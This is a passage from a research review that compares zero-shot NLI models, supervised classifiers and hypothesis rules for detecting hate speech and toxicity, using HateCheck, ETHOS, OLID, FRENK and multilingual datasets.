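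They then required the text outside the quotation to have a protected target as well, but this recovered only 6.9 of the 100 points. They attribute this to counterspeech naming protected groups or being closely associated with them. The association seems important, since the example above names no group once the placeholder is in. The rule therefore works only if it ignores the writer's own words, which makes it easy to evade.

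The rule does not help with counterspeech that lacks quotation marks, even in its original form. With all four rules, the model classifies only 8.5% of those cases and 38.3% of the negated hate correctly. These two types account for about three quarters of the remaining false positives.

The self-reference rule raises accuracy on reclaimed slurs from 33.3% to 65.4% and also stops some harmless profanity from being flagged as hateful. However, it lowers accuracy on implicit hate by 10 points. This may be because hateful sentences can also be in the first person, as in HateCheck's implicit hate template "I'd rather die than date [IDENTITY]", and the rule treats them as harmless because the writers talk about themselves.

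The hypothesis "This text is about myself" detects reclaimed slurs poorly. It picked out 42% of them, and only 28% of the texts it picked out were reclaimed slurs. Goldzycher and Schneider warn that these figures are rough, because they had to treat all reclaimed slurs as self-directed and all other texts as not self-directed.

The comparison rule had no effect on the detection of implicit hate, which it was meant to improve. All eight of its corrections were to hateful texts with slurs or misspellings. The main hypothesis had missed only 15 cases of implicit hate, and many of them may not have involved animals.

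### Results on ETHOS

The rules were based on errors on HateCheck, so a good result there was to be expected. Goldzycher and Schneider also tested them on ETHOS, which had not been used to design them.

For *ETHOS*, Mollas, Chrysopoulou and colleagues (2020) had about five crowdworkers judge each of the 998 comments, and 433 (43.4%) counted as hate speech. Labelling every comment as not hate speech would therefore be right 56.6% of the time. Goldzycher and Schneider give the shares of the two classes as 64.1% and 25.9%, which add up to only 90%, so at least one must be wrong.

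ETHOS defines hate speech by characteristics such as religion rather than by a list of groups. Goldzycher and Schneider therefore tried a second version of the target rule, with hypotheses such as "This text is about religion". The other characteristics were gender, sexual orientation, race, ethnicity, disability and national origin.

| Rules | Accuracy on ETHOS (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6 |
| Target, with groups | 75.5 |
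| Target, with characteristics | 78.7 |
| Quotation | 69.6 |
| Self-reference | 71.3 |
| Comparison | 69.5 |
| Target (characteristics) and self-reference | 79.7 |
| All four | 79.6 |

The total gain of 10.0 points is larger than the gain on HateCheck and brings the method close to the 80.0% of a BERT model trained on ETHOS. Goldzycher and Schneider concluded that the rules generally carry over to other data.

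This conclusion is reasonable for the target rule, which provides 9.1 of the 10 points. The rule follows from the definition of hate speech, so someone who had never seen HateCheck could have written it. Even the original list of groups, which leaves out many that people attack online, gained 5.9 points.

ETHOS may suit this rule unusually well, though. Mollas and colleagues took some of the comments from RoastMe, a Reddit forum whose members ask others to insult them. Many of those insults are presumably aimed at one person rather than a protected group, and the rule removes this kind of false positive. They also chose mostly comments that were difficult for an earlier classifier, so ETHOS does not represent ordinary comments.

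The other rules helped little or not at all on ETHOS. The quotation rule produced the largest gain on HateCheck but none on ETHOS. Either few of the ETHOS comments quote hate speech to condemn it, or those that do rarely use quotation marks. The comparison rule reduced the number of correctly classified comments by about one, and the self-reference rule increased it by about 17.

### Further evidence on overfitting

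Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) reported less favourable results in a later study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, which tested the target, quotation and self-reference rules in five languages other than English. They dropped the comparison rule because it had shown no clear benefit. On translated and adapted versions of HateCheck, the rules clearly improved an NLI model that had no training on hate speech. On ordinary tweets in the same languages, the rules occasionally helped a little but mostly made the results worse.

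We would expect this pattern if the rules suited HateCheck but not hate speech in general. Goldzycher and colleagues found it unsurprising, since the rules came from an analysis of HateCheck. But they also switched to a multilingual model smaller than BART-MNLI, and they suggest that it judged the supporting hypotheses less accurately. If a model often misses protected targets, a rule that clears texts without one will wrongly clear hateful texts. The study therefore shows that the rules can fail on real data, but not how much of the failure is due to the rules rather than the model.

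In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) found a similar difference between test cases and real text. They fine-tuned BERT on some of HateCheck's types and tested it on others. Accuracy on a type left out of training improved if the training included related types. When they left out a whole class of related types, accuracy on that class did not improve, and macro F1 on two ordinary collections of tweets fell. This is only an indirect argument against four handwritten rules, which have much less room to overfit than a network with millions of adjustable weights.

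Röttger and colleagues had warned against reading too much into good scores on HateCheck. A low score on one type of case reveals a weakness, but a high score shows only that the weakness did not appear in the cases tested. For example, the quotation rule's score of 100% is very little evidence of how it would handle real quotations.

### Better ways to recognise counterspeech and reclaimed slurs

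Quotation marks are an unreliable sign of counterspeech. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, note that people often leave them out when writing informally online. One reply in their data begins, "What do you mean by being forced fed?" It repeats words from a hostile comment about Islam in schools without quotation marks, so the rule would miss it.

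Gligorić and colleagues asked language models two separate questions about such replies: whether the writer uses the harmful words or only mentions them, and whether the text is harmful. GPT-4, now an old model, wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful. Across replies to hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 4.5% when it had answered the first question correctly and 15.8% when it hadn't. Explaining the distinction between using and mentioning words in the prompt also reduced the errors. These results support judging the writer's attitude separately, as the quotation rule tries to do, but suggest doing so without relying on punctuation.

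Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify, because the same words can be friendly or abusive depending on who writes them. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) tried to estimate whether each tweet's writer belonged to the LGBTQ+ community. They had an LLM judge this from the tweet and the writer's short biography, trained one network on those judgements, and combined it with a second network trained to recognise reclaimed slurs.

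This extra step did not help. Macro F1 was 0.88 for Italian tweets and 0.64 for Spanish ones, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a single network given the same tweets and biographies, and the differences could be due to chance. One reason may be that membership in the community is only a weak clue that a tweet contains a reclaimed slur. The LLM judged 430 of the Italian tweets to be from people affiliated with the community, but only 207 Italian tweets contained a reclaimed slur, so at least half of those 430 did not. Tedeschini and Fasulo also acknowledge that guessing people's identities raises concerns about privacy and stereotyping. The hypothesis "This text is about myself" avoids that problem but uses even less information about the writer.

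### Later uses of combined hypotheses

*GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) reused the rules most directly, to check test data. It had GPT-3.5 write more natural examples of HateCheck's types, then used BART-MNLI to discard those that did not fit, with a combination of hypotheses for each type. For negated hate, the model first had to predict that the example entailed "That text contains a negation." A program then deleted the negating words, so that "No immigrant deserves to die" would become something like "immigrant deserves to die", and the model had to predict that the remaining text contained hate speech against the group in question.

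The filter kept 4,731 of 5,874 examples. In a sample that an expert checked, the share that fitted the intended type rose from 83.3% to 88.6%. The improvement is modest, and the task is easier than detecting hate speech because the program is given the type and group to look for, information a moderator doesn't have. Deleting the negation and testing what remains might still help with one of the two largest groups of errors that the original rules leave, but Jin and colleagues did not test it as a detector.

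Others have adapted the target rule. *Detecting Hate Speech Targeting Protected Groups* proposes hypotheses about protected groups for languages with little labelled data.

More recent studies also use separate questions but put them to LLMs. *xList-Hate* (2026) gives an LLM a checklist of yes-or-no questions, each in a separate prompt, and never asks whether the text is hate speech. This prevents the LLM from choosing a label first and fitting its other answers to it. Goldzycher and Schneider's rules lack this protection because they start with the main hypothesis and only correct its result. However, unlike an NLI model, an LLM sometimes refuses to answer a question about hateful text, and *xList-Hate* then has to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to get an answer.

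*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) applies separate questions to German criminal law. Its test data is 1,000 social media posts, each with 15 labels for elements of the offence of incitement to hatred. Logical operators combine the elements into a verdict. The paper contrasts this with describing the same logic to an LLM in a prompt, which lets the model give a verdict that contradicts its own findings. Working out the legal elements and how they fit together took about three hours, far less than labelling a training set normally takes.

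*To Jev or Not?* (2026) addresses two of the weaknesses in the original rules. For HateCheck, it labels a text hateful only if the text targets a protected group and abuses that same target, so a text that mentions immigrants but insults the writer's boss would not qualify. It also takes its questions and rules from each dataset's documentation and finalizes them before the evaluation, whereas Goldzycher and Schneider wrote theirs after seeing which HateCheck cases the model got wrong.

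## Accuracy compared with supervised classifiers

Whether an NLI model is more accurate than a supervised classifier depends mainly on where the classifier's training examples came from. Classifiers tested in-domain, on comments from the same source as their training examples, are almost always more accurate, usually by five points or more. When researchers test them cross-domain, on comments from another platform with a different definition of toxicity, they can lose most of that advantage and sometimes all of it.

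### In-domain results

Yuzbashyan and colleagues used the best of 111 hypotheses for each of their three models and compared the results with those of supervised classifiers from *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Detection by Reducing the False Positive Rate* (Markov and Daelemans, 2021). Markov and Daelemans had trained these classifiers on either 7,939 Facebook comments from FRENK or 13,240 tweets from OLID. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, and trained a support vector machine (SVM), an older method, on features such as emotion words and entries in a hate speech dictionary. Their ensemble labels each comment by a majority vote of these three classifiers. The simplest system they tried, a "bag of words", counts the words in a comment and ignores their order.

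The table gives macro F1 multiplied by 100.

| System | Training examples | FRENK | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Same dataset | 79.7 | 83.2 |
| BERT | Same dataset | 78.3 | 82.2 |
| Bag of words | Same dataset | 70.9 | 72.5 |
| Ensemble | The other dataset | 69.7 | 73.6 |
| BERT | The other dataset | 69.4 | 72.1 |
| Bag of words | The other dataset | 65.5 | 63.8 |
| Flan-T5 | Zero-shot | 73.4 | 78.5 |
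| BART-MNLI | Zero-shot | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-XNLI-ANLI | Zero-shot | 70.4 | 72.8 |

In-domain, the ensemble beats BART-MNLI by 7.3 points on FRENK and 9.9 on OLID. Even a bag-of-words classifier trained on several thousand labelled comments from the target dataset works about as well as XLM-RoBERTa with its best hypothesis.

The ensemble's 83.2 on OLID is close to the best result in the 2019 competition built around that dataset. *OffensEval 2023* (Zampieri et al., 2023) reports that a BERT model placed first among 104 entries with 82.9.

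Ghilene and colleagues trained BERT and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, on each of 12 datasets and compared them with four NLI models. The next table gives the macro F1, multiplied by 100, of the better supervised classifier and the best NLI model.

| Dataset | Texts | Supervised | NLI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Tweets | 73.0 | 47.3 | 25.7 |
| Reddit | Posts | 83.0 | 58.0 | 25.0 |
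| Gab | Posts | 89.0 | 67.1 | 21.9 |
| Founta | Tweets | 73.7 | 57.5 | 16.2 |
| Fox | Discussion threads | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
| OLID | Tweets | 71.9 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
| HASOC 2020 | Facebook posts | 52.5 | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| HatEval | Tweets | 70.6 | 61.4 | 9.2 |
| HASOC 2019 | Facebook posts and tweets | 39.9 | 30.9 | 9.0 |
| Stormfront | Discussion threads | 68.4 | 62.6 | 5.8 |
| TRAC | Facebook posts | 69.2 | 64.2 | 5.0 |
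| Grimminger | Tweets | 51.9 | 56.1 | −4.2 |

The NLI models score an average of 12.3 points lower than the supervised classifiers, though Ghilene and colleagues call their performance "slightly lower". An NLI model does better on only one dataset, Grimminger, where the supervised classifiers had learned very little. Grimminger has two labels, and a program that always chose the more common one could score almost 50.

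The supervised scores may also be too low. Logistic regression beat BERT on 10 of the 12 datasets, which is unusual, and BERT scored only 65.6 on OLID, compared with 82.2 for Markov and Daelemans. The NLI models also did worse than in the other study. BART-MNLI scored 61.6 on OLID instead of 73.3, perhaps because Ghilene and colleagues used "neutral speech" as the alternative to "offensive speech", which poorly describes most harmless tweets. Since the supervised and NLI models both scored lower, the gap between them on OLID is about ten points in both studies if we leave out Flan-T5.

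### Cross-domain results

Yuzbashyan and colleagues concluded that zero-shot classification outperforms supervised classifiers tested outside their training domain, and so may be the better choice for anyone without labelled comments. On FRENK, all three of their zero-shot models beat the ensemble trained on OLID, by 3.7, 2.7 and 0.7 points. On OLID, however, only Flan-T5 beats the ensemble trained on FRENK. BART-MNLI falls short by 0.3 points and XLM-RoBERTa by 0.8, although both do better than BERT or RoBERTa alone.

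The OLID scores come from different sets of tweets. Yuzbashyan and colleagues used the 860 tweets in the official test set, of which 27.9% are offensive. For their cross-domain tests, Markov and Daelemans merged the training and test sets, and the precision they report (63.9%) is consistent with using all 14,100 tweets, of which 32.9% are offensive. If the ensemble made errors at the same rates on the 860 tweets, its macro F1 would be about 72.9, between the scores of BART-MNLI and XLM-RoBERTa. Differences this small on 860 tweets could easily be due to chance.

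The choice of hypothesis matters more, because a user without labels can't tell which of 111 wordings works best. Yuzbashyan and colleagues published nine scores to show how paraphrasing affects Flan-T5 on FRENK. Only one, 71.8 for "This text contains hateful content", is above the ensemble's 69.7. These nine may not be typical, but a user who chose a sensible wording without testing it could easily have done worse than a classifier trained on tweets about other subjects. The supervised results involve much less selection, since the ensemble is the best of only seven systems.

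Macro F1 also doesn't show which kinds of errors a classifier makes on a new dataset. The table gives the ensemble's false positive rates, and its recall as calculated from the published figures.

| Tested on | Trained on | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRENK | FRENK | 72 | 13.3 |
| FRENK | OLID | 49 | 11.4 |
| OLID | OLID | 71 | 6.8 |
| OLID | FRENK | 66 | 18.3 |

The ensemble trained on OLID misses half of the hateful comments in FRENK, while the one trained on FRENK flags far too many harmless tweets in OLID. The OLID ensemble probably misses those comments because OLID counts any profanity as offensive, whereas FRENK consists of comments about LGBT people and migrants, which can be hostile without swearing. Yuzbashyan and colleagues report only macro F1 for their own models, so we can't tell whether an NLI model would avoid these errors or replace them with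 others.

Supervised classifiers sometimes lose less than this. The ensemble keeps 87% of its in-domain score on FRENK and 88% on OLID. In *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022) trained classifiers on tweets about some topics, such as gender or religion, and tested them on tweets about others. In English, the classifiers recovered 96% of the in-domain score on average.

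Their topics all come from one collection with one set of labelling rules, so this was an easier test than moving between FRENK and OLID. If the ensemble had kept 96% of its score, it would have reached about 76.5 on FRENK and 79.9 on OLID, more than any of the zero-shot models. The case for an NLI model is therefore strongest when the available training data follows a different definition of toxicity or comes from a very different platform. A new topic alone may not justify giving up a trained classifier.

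### Flan-T5's earlier training

Flan-T5 has the best zero-shot scores on both datasets and is the only model that clearly beats the cross-domain ensemble on OLID. Flan-T5's training was much broader than the collection of NLI datasets that Yuzbashyan and colleagues describe. Zampieri and colleagues mention over 1,000 tasks, and *The Flan Collection* (2023), which describes the training data, reports that the data contain most of the tasks in earlier collections.

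One of those earlier collections, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), has more than 1,600 tasks, including some on toxicity classification. A copy on Hugging Face includes a task that sorts Jigsaw comments into insults and non-insults. Another task, *task1502 hatexplain classification*, also on Hugging Face, sorts tweets into hate speech, offensive and normal. *Super-NaturalInstructions* kept 12 kinds of task out of training to test models on them, including textual entailment and title generation, but not toxicity.

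Flan-T5 has very probably learned from labelled toxic comments, so its results should not count as strictly zero-shot. It is unclear whether those comments included tweets from OLID. If they did, that would further inflate its score on OLID.

A result from Zampieri and colleagues fits this explanation, because the score of a model that had already learned the task would not depend on carefully chosen wording. They gave Flan-T5 a short definition of offensive comments and asked whether each of OLID's 860 test tweets was offensive. Flan-T5 scored 79.3 with this one prompt, slightly higher than with the best of 111 hypotheses.

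Apart from Flan-T5's results, there is little evidence of a zero-shot advantage. BART-MNLI and XLM-RoBERTa score slightly higher than the cross-domain ensemble on FRENK and about the same on OLID, but both comparisons use hypotheses chosen using the test labels.

### HateCheck and ETHOS

In the best-known result in favour of NLI models, Goldzycher and Schneider found BART-MNLI more accurate on HateCheck than every supervised system that Röttger and colleagues had tested. On ETHOS, the same model did much worse than classifiers trained on that dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent.

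| System | HateCheck | ETHOS |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 68.8 | 56.6 |
| Two BERT classifiers trained on tweets | 60.2 and 63.2 | – |
| Perspective API, December 2020 | 76.6 | – |
| SVM trained on ETHOS | – | 66.4 |
| BERT trained on ETHOS | – | 80.0 |
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) trained on ETHOS | – | 80.4 |
| BART-MNLI, one hypothesis | 79.4 | 69.6 |
| BART-MNLI, four rules | 87.3 | 79.6 |

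The HateCheck result, which Yuzbashyan and colleagues cite as evidence that NLI models can outperform fine-tuned ones, is better evidence that the supervised systems were weak on this test. Both BERT classifiers were less accurate than a program that labels everything hateful. HateCheck has no training set, so every supervised system is tested outside the domain it was trained on, and Röttger and colleagues chose many of the cases because detectors were known to handle them poorly. A classifier that mislabels sentences like "No immigrant deserves to die" can still do well on a forum where they are rare.

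HateCheck's high share of hateful cases also favours BART-MNLI, which has a recall of 96.2% but a false positive rate of 57.5%. If 31.2% of the cases were hateful instead of 68.8%, the same rates would give an accuracy of 59%. On ordinary comments, the model would probably label more of the harmless texts correctly, since few of them imitate hate speech as closely as HateCheck's do. But its 2.8-point lead over Perspective API depends on HateCheck's mix of texts, which no real platform has.

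Jigsaw also released a new version of Perspective API in 2022, after that test, and Goldzycher and Schneider assumed that it would score higher on HateCheck.

Results on ETHOS are a better guide to accuracy on real comments. BERT beats the single hypothesis there by more than ten points, even though the whole dataset has fewer than 1,000 comments. The four rules remove almost all of that gap. The remaining differences between 79.6%, 80.0% and 80.4% are smaller than the standard error of about 1.3 points, so they mean very little. The supervised classifiers were trained on ETHOS's own labels, so matching them is a good result for the rules.

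Training on labeled data does not guarantee higher accuracy than the zero-shot method. The SVM was trained on the same dataset as BERT but scored 3.2 points below the single hypothesis, probably because it had no pretraining and had to learn which words matter from a few hundred comments.

### How many labelled examples are needed

ETHOS suggests that several hundred labelled comments can be enough for BERT to outperform zero-shot classification. Fine-tuning an NLI model instead may take even fewer.

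In ordinary fine-tuning, developers attach a new final layer with random weights to a pretrained network, which then has to learn each label from the examples alone. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner*, kept the NLI format so that the label would already mean something to the model. Their method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a large RoBERTa network on MNLI.
2. Pair every labelled tweet with the same hypothesis, such as "It is hate speech". The correct answer is "entailed" for offensive tweets and "not entailed" for harmless ones.
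3. Continue training on these pairs, then classify new tweets by pairing them with that hypothesis.

The test used 3,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection, with up to 3,000 others for training. Always choosing the most common label would be right 66.8% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the figures for small training sets are averages over five random samples of training tweets.

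| Labelled tweets | Ordinary fine-tuning | NLI format without MNLI | NLI format after MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per class | 70.0 | 71.2 | 76.6 |
| 16 per class | 81.2 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| 32 per class | 88.0 | 90.1 | 88.8 |
| All 3,000 | 94.3 | – | 95.1 |

Starting from an NLI model helps most when there are very few labels. It adds 6.6 points with 8 tweets per class and 5.5 points with 16, but less than one point with 32, when the network does just as well without any MNLI training. The NLI format is still slightly ahead with all 3,000 tweets.

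The hypothesis seems to matter as much as the NLI training. Wang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on MNLI and then replacing the final layer, as in ordinary fine-tuning. With 8 tweets per class, this gave only 62.4%, worse than always choosing the most common label. The MNLI training helped only when the new task was also phrased as entailment.

The wording of the hypothesis still affects the result after training. With 8 tweets per class, "This tweet contains offensive words" reached 83.2% and "This tweet contains hate speech" 82.6%, compared with 76.6% for "It is hate speech". In Goldzycher and Schneider's zero-shot tests, "contains hate speech" also did better than "is hate speech". Even the absurd hypothesis "It is peace and love" reached 74.3%, more than ordinary fine-tuning, so a few examples can partly override what a hypothesis means.

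With small samples, accuracy also depends on which tweets are chosen. Across five samples of 8 tweets per class, the standard deviation of accuracy was 3.5 points for the NLI method and 5.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. A user has only one sample, so their accuracy may be several points above or below the average.

Wang and colleagues do not give a zero-shot score for these tweets, so their results can't show exactly how many labelled examples a classifier needs to beat it. The tweets are also fairly easy to classify, since ordinary fine-tuning reaches 94.3% with 3,000 of them. With more than twice as many examples, RoBERTa reached a macro F1 of only 78.5 on FRENK, so 32 examples per class may not be enough for comments like those.

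Collecting eight examples per class also involves reading many comments that won't be used. If 10% of the comments on a platform are toxic, someone has to read about 80 comments to find eight toxic ones, and about 320 to find 32. Using a zero-shot classifier to find likely candidates would be faster, but the examples would leave out the kinds of toxic comment that the classifier misses.

Another study of the same collection shows that training on balanced samples can lower accuracy. Zhang, Fan and Zhang (2022), in *CONENTAIL*, kept all three of its labels (hate speech, offensive and neither). They tested their model with and without earlier training on 47 other classification datasets. The version with this training got 78.3% accuracy without any labelled tweets. After training on ten tweets per label, it did no better than the version without the earlier training, which got 44.7%.

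The drop is less alarming than it looks, because the first figure was only slightly better than a program would get by always answering "offensive", the label for about 77% of the tweets. Ten examples of each label may have led the model to treat the three labels as equally common, when only 6% of the tweets are hate speech. Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy, not macro F1, which would have shown whether the model got better or worse at recognising the two rarer labels.

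People choosing between the two approaches have often already labelled some of their own comments, because they need a labelled sample to measure how accurate a zero-shot classifier is on them. With a few hundred labels, they can also train a supervised classifier and compare the two by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the sample and testing on the rest. This takes little extra work and measures how the two classifiers perform on those particular comments, which none of the published comparisons can do.

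## Performance in languages other than English

If an NLI model is too inaccurate on English comments, users can usually train a classifier on existing labelled data instead. Most other languages have little or no such data, so zero-shot classification is more useful there. However, almost all results so far come from English text, and NLI models learn inference mainly from English sentence pairs or translations of them.

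### One network for 100 languages

XLM-RoBERTa uses one network and one set of tokens for all its languages. During pretraining it learns to represent words with similar meanings in similar ways across languages, although its training text contains no paired translations. NLI fine-tuning adjusts this shared network, so much of what the model learns from English pairs also applies to other languages. XLM-RoBERTa-XNLI was also trained directly to relate text across languages, because some of its training pairs had a premise in one language and a hypothesis in another.

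Suppose a user pairs the Spanish comment "Nadie quiere leer tus opiniones" ("Nobody wants to read your opinions") with "This text is toxic." The network computes the usual three logits with no translation step. The reliability of those logits should depend on where the comment's language occurred in training:

- **In pretraining and in XNLI**, like Arabic, Hindi and Spanish. XLM-RoBERTa-XNLI trained on 7,500 NLI pairs in each of these languages, all translated from English.
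- **In pretraining only**, like Italian and Portuguese. The model knows the language but has to apply inference that it learned in other languages.
- **In neither**, like Yoruba and Igbo. The tokeniser can still split the text into pieces, but the model knows little about what they mean, apart from borrowed words and names.

Accuracy varies a good deal even among the XNLI languages. morit's Twitter-based model labels 81.3% of the Spanish pairs correctly, 77.6% of the Arabic, 75.7% of the Hindi and 71.6% of the Swahili. Hugging Face's *XLM-ROBERTA-BASE-XNLI-EN* describes a similar model fine-tuned only on English pairs and mentions "some effectiveness in other languages", but gives no figures. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) extends XNLI to Burmese with training and test pairs.

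There is some evidence on toxic text in languages that appear only in a model's pretraining data, but apparently none for languages absent from all its training data. Goldzycher and colleagues acknowledge that all five languages they tested appeared in pretraining.

### The language of the hypothesis

Researchers have chosen different languages for the hypothesis. *ZeroBERTo* (2022), which classified Portuguese news with XLM-RoBERTa-XNLI, used Portuguese hypotheses. Goldzycher and colleagues kept English hypotheses for their multilingual models and used Google Translate to produce hypotheses for monolingual models. An argument for English is that multilingual models are usually trained on more English than any other language, while an argument for matching the language of the text is that the premise and hypothesis are in the same language in most XNLI training pairs.

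Bareiß, Klinger and Barnes (2024), in *English Prompts are Better for NLI-based Zero-Shot Emotion Classification ...*, compared English hypotheses with hypotheses in the language of the text. They tested six multilingual NLI models with seven types of hypothesis on texts in 18 languages. On Facebook posts, English hypotheses did better in every language, by an average of 0.025 in macro F1. They were also slightly better on German descriptions of events (by 0.013) and about equal on Spanish tweets.

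English hypotheses are therefore a sensible default, but their advantage is small and may come partly from clumsy translations. The researchers used Google Translate for the other languages and checked the translations only in German and Spanish. The result may also not hold for toxicity classification with a single hypothesis and a fixed threshold, because it has no competing labels as emotion classification does. No toxicity study appears to have compared English hypotheses with translated ones.

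Bareiß and colleagues also found that wordings that did well in one language tended to do well in others. On their three datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.62 to 0.90 between languages but only 0.18 to 0.40 between models. The weak correlation between models agrees with the advice of Yuzbashyan and colleagues to look for a new hypothesis when changing models. The results also suggest that a user could choose a wording on labelled English comments and apply it to Hindi ones, though this too is untested for toxicity.

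### Multilingual HateCheck

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), an extension of HateCheck, is the main test set for hate speech in languages other than English. It contains 36,582 short cases written by native speakers of Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. The writers adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally, and they chose groups that matter locally, such as lower-caste people in Hindi. It omits reclaimed slurs and innocent words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

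About 70% of the cases are hateful, so labelling everything hateful gives a macro F1 of 0.41. The Arabic cases are in Egyptian dialect and the Hindi cases are in Latin letters, whereas XNLI uses Modern Standard Arabic and Hindi in Devanagari. An NLI model's XNLI accuracy in these two languages therefore probably overstates how well it will do on these cases.

Röttger and colleagues used the cases to test a supervised classifier, an XLM-RoBERTa model trained on hateful and harmless tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Its macro F1 was 0.70 in Spanish and Italian and 0.72 in Mandarin, a language absent from its hate speech training data, but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.58 in Hindi. It correctly labelled as non-hateful only 10% of the Arabic counterspeech that quotes hate speech and 10% of the negated hateful statements in Hindi.

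This classifier also flagged many positive statements about protected groups. It left 81% of such statements unflagged in Italian, its best language, and 40% in Hindi, while BART-MNLI left 97% unflagged in English. An NLI model might keep that advantage in other languages, but nobody appears to have published results for an NLI model in those languages broken down by type of case.

### NLI training compared with training on English hate speech

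The most thorough test of NLI models on hate speech in other languages is the 2023 study by Goldzycher and colleagues, which covers Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. They asked whether NLI training helps when only a few labelled examples are available. Their main model was the smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa with extra pretraining on tweets, which they trained in up to three stages:

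1. NLI fine-tuning, either on MNLI and all of XNLI with the languages mixed, or only on the part of XNLI in the language of interest.
2. Fine-tuning on English hate speech, using either ordinary tweets or texts that annotators wrote to fool classifiers.
3. Fine-tuning on 20, 200 or 2,000 labelled tweets in the language of interest.

They could skip any stage, which let them compare the stages' effects. Models with NLI training kept the NLI format throughout, with "This text is hate speech" as the hypothesis. Hateful texts counted as entailing it and other texts as contradicting it. They trained ten models for each combination and averaged the results.

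Much of this work uses "zero-shot" loosely. A model may be trained on thousands of labelled English examples but none in Hindi, which makes it zero-shot for the language but not for toxicity. In the stricter sense, a model is zero-shot only if it was trained on no labelled toxicity examples in either language.

The table shows why English training is hard to outperform. It gives macro F1 for models without NLI training, averaged for this report across the five languages using the published scores.

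| Test set | Training | 20 tweets | 200 tweets | 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Target language only | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Tweets | English texts written to fool classifiers, then target language | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Multilingual HateCheck | Target language only | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Multilingual HateCheck | English texts written to fool classifiers, then target language | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

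On tweets, English training adds 16 points with 20 labelled examples and nothing with 2,000. Training on ordinary English tweets gave the same averages.

Goldzycher and colleagues found that NLI training almost always improved the multilingual model in the three tested languages that XNLI covers, though the benefit shrank as the number of labelled tweets grew. Training on all of XNLI worked slightly better than training on one language. But NLI training did worse than training on English hate speech data, whatever the number of labelled examples. It also did not improve models pretrained on a single language, except on HateCheck.

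Some of the improvement on HateCheck may come from flagging more texts. After training on 200 or 2,000 Arabic or Hindi tweets, the multilingual model scored only 0.23 or 0.24, the score for labelling every case harmless. Only 22.5% of the Arabic tweets and 12.3% of the Hindi ones are hateful, so the model may have learned to expect very little hate speech. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) reports similar scores in French (0.26 and 0.27) for two classifiers trained on tweets of which 11% were hateful. Any method that makes such a model flag more texts will raise its score on HateCheck, because most cases there are hateful.

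Adding NLI training to English hate speech training helped a little when there were few labelled tweets in the target language. With none, the combination did better than English training alone in Arabic, Hindi and Italian, and about as well in Spanish and Portuguese. The average gain across languages disappeared beyond 20 labelled examples. On HateCheck, adding NLI training tended to help models trained on ordinary English tweets and to hurt those trained on texts written to fool classifiers.

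NLI training clearly improved on ordinary fine-tuning in Italian and Portuguese, even though neither language is in XNLI. However, both are closely related to Spanish and French, which XNLI includes. Goldzycher and colleagues point out that less closely related languages may benefit less.

The rules for target, quotation and self-reference mostly hurt performance on tweets, but they helped when the available English training data did not resemble the test cases. On HateCheck, for many of the languages, an NLI model with the rules did better with no English hate speech training than with training on English tweets. Training on the English texts written to fool classifiers worked better still.

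Goldzycher and colleagues recommend training on English hate speech data for general use. They suggest NLI training when suitable English data is scarce, for example for hate speech against one group. Labelled English data already exists for ordinary hate speech, so a user who wants to detect it in Hindi has little reason to rely on a purely zero-shot NLI model.

### Arabic hypotheses

More recently, Fat'hAlalim, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported much better results in *Detecting Hate Speech Targeting Protected Groups in Arabic Using Hypothesis Engineering*. They tested XLM-RoBERTa-XNLI with Arabic hypotheses and reached up to 80% accuracy, but their test data is so unbalanced that labelling every text hateful would have done almost as well.

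Researchers tested 36 hypotheses on the 3,570 Arabic cases of Multilingual HateCheck, 70% of which are hateful. They made the hypotheses by combining each of nine openings, such as "This text contains", with the Arabic for "hate speech", "hate-inciting speech", "provocative hate speech" or "hateful". Accuracy ranged from 45% to 69%. After the researchers standardised the spelling and reduced words to their dictionary forms, the best hypotheses reached 70%, so none did better than always answering "hateful".

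One of those best hypotheses was "Containing provocative hate speech". Its recall was 99% and its precision 71%, so it flagged more than nine out of ten harmless cases. Fat'hAlalim and colleagues chose it for a second experiment. They added the name of a protected group to the hypothesis and tested it only on cases about that group. This excluded 294 cases without a protected target, all of them harmless, and raised the share of hateful cases to 76%.

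| Group | Cases | Always "hateful" (%) | NLI model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 534 | 76 | 76 |
| Immigrants | 437 | 76 | 73 |
| Jews | 437 | 76 | 80 |
| Black people | 485 | 76 | 78 |
| Trans people | 437 | 76 | 75 |
| Gay people | 509 | 76 | 77 |
| Disabled people | 437 | 76 | 79 |

The average is about 77%, one point above the baseline. The 80% figure is the highest of seven results, each with a standard error of about two points. The researchers had also chosen the hypothesis using the same cases. Even in the group with 80% accuracy, the published precision and recall imply that the model flagged about two thirds of the harmless cases.

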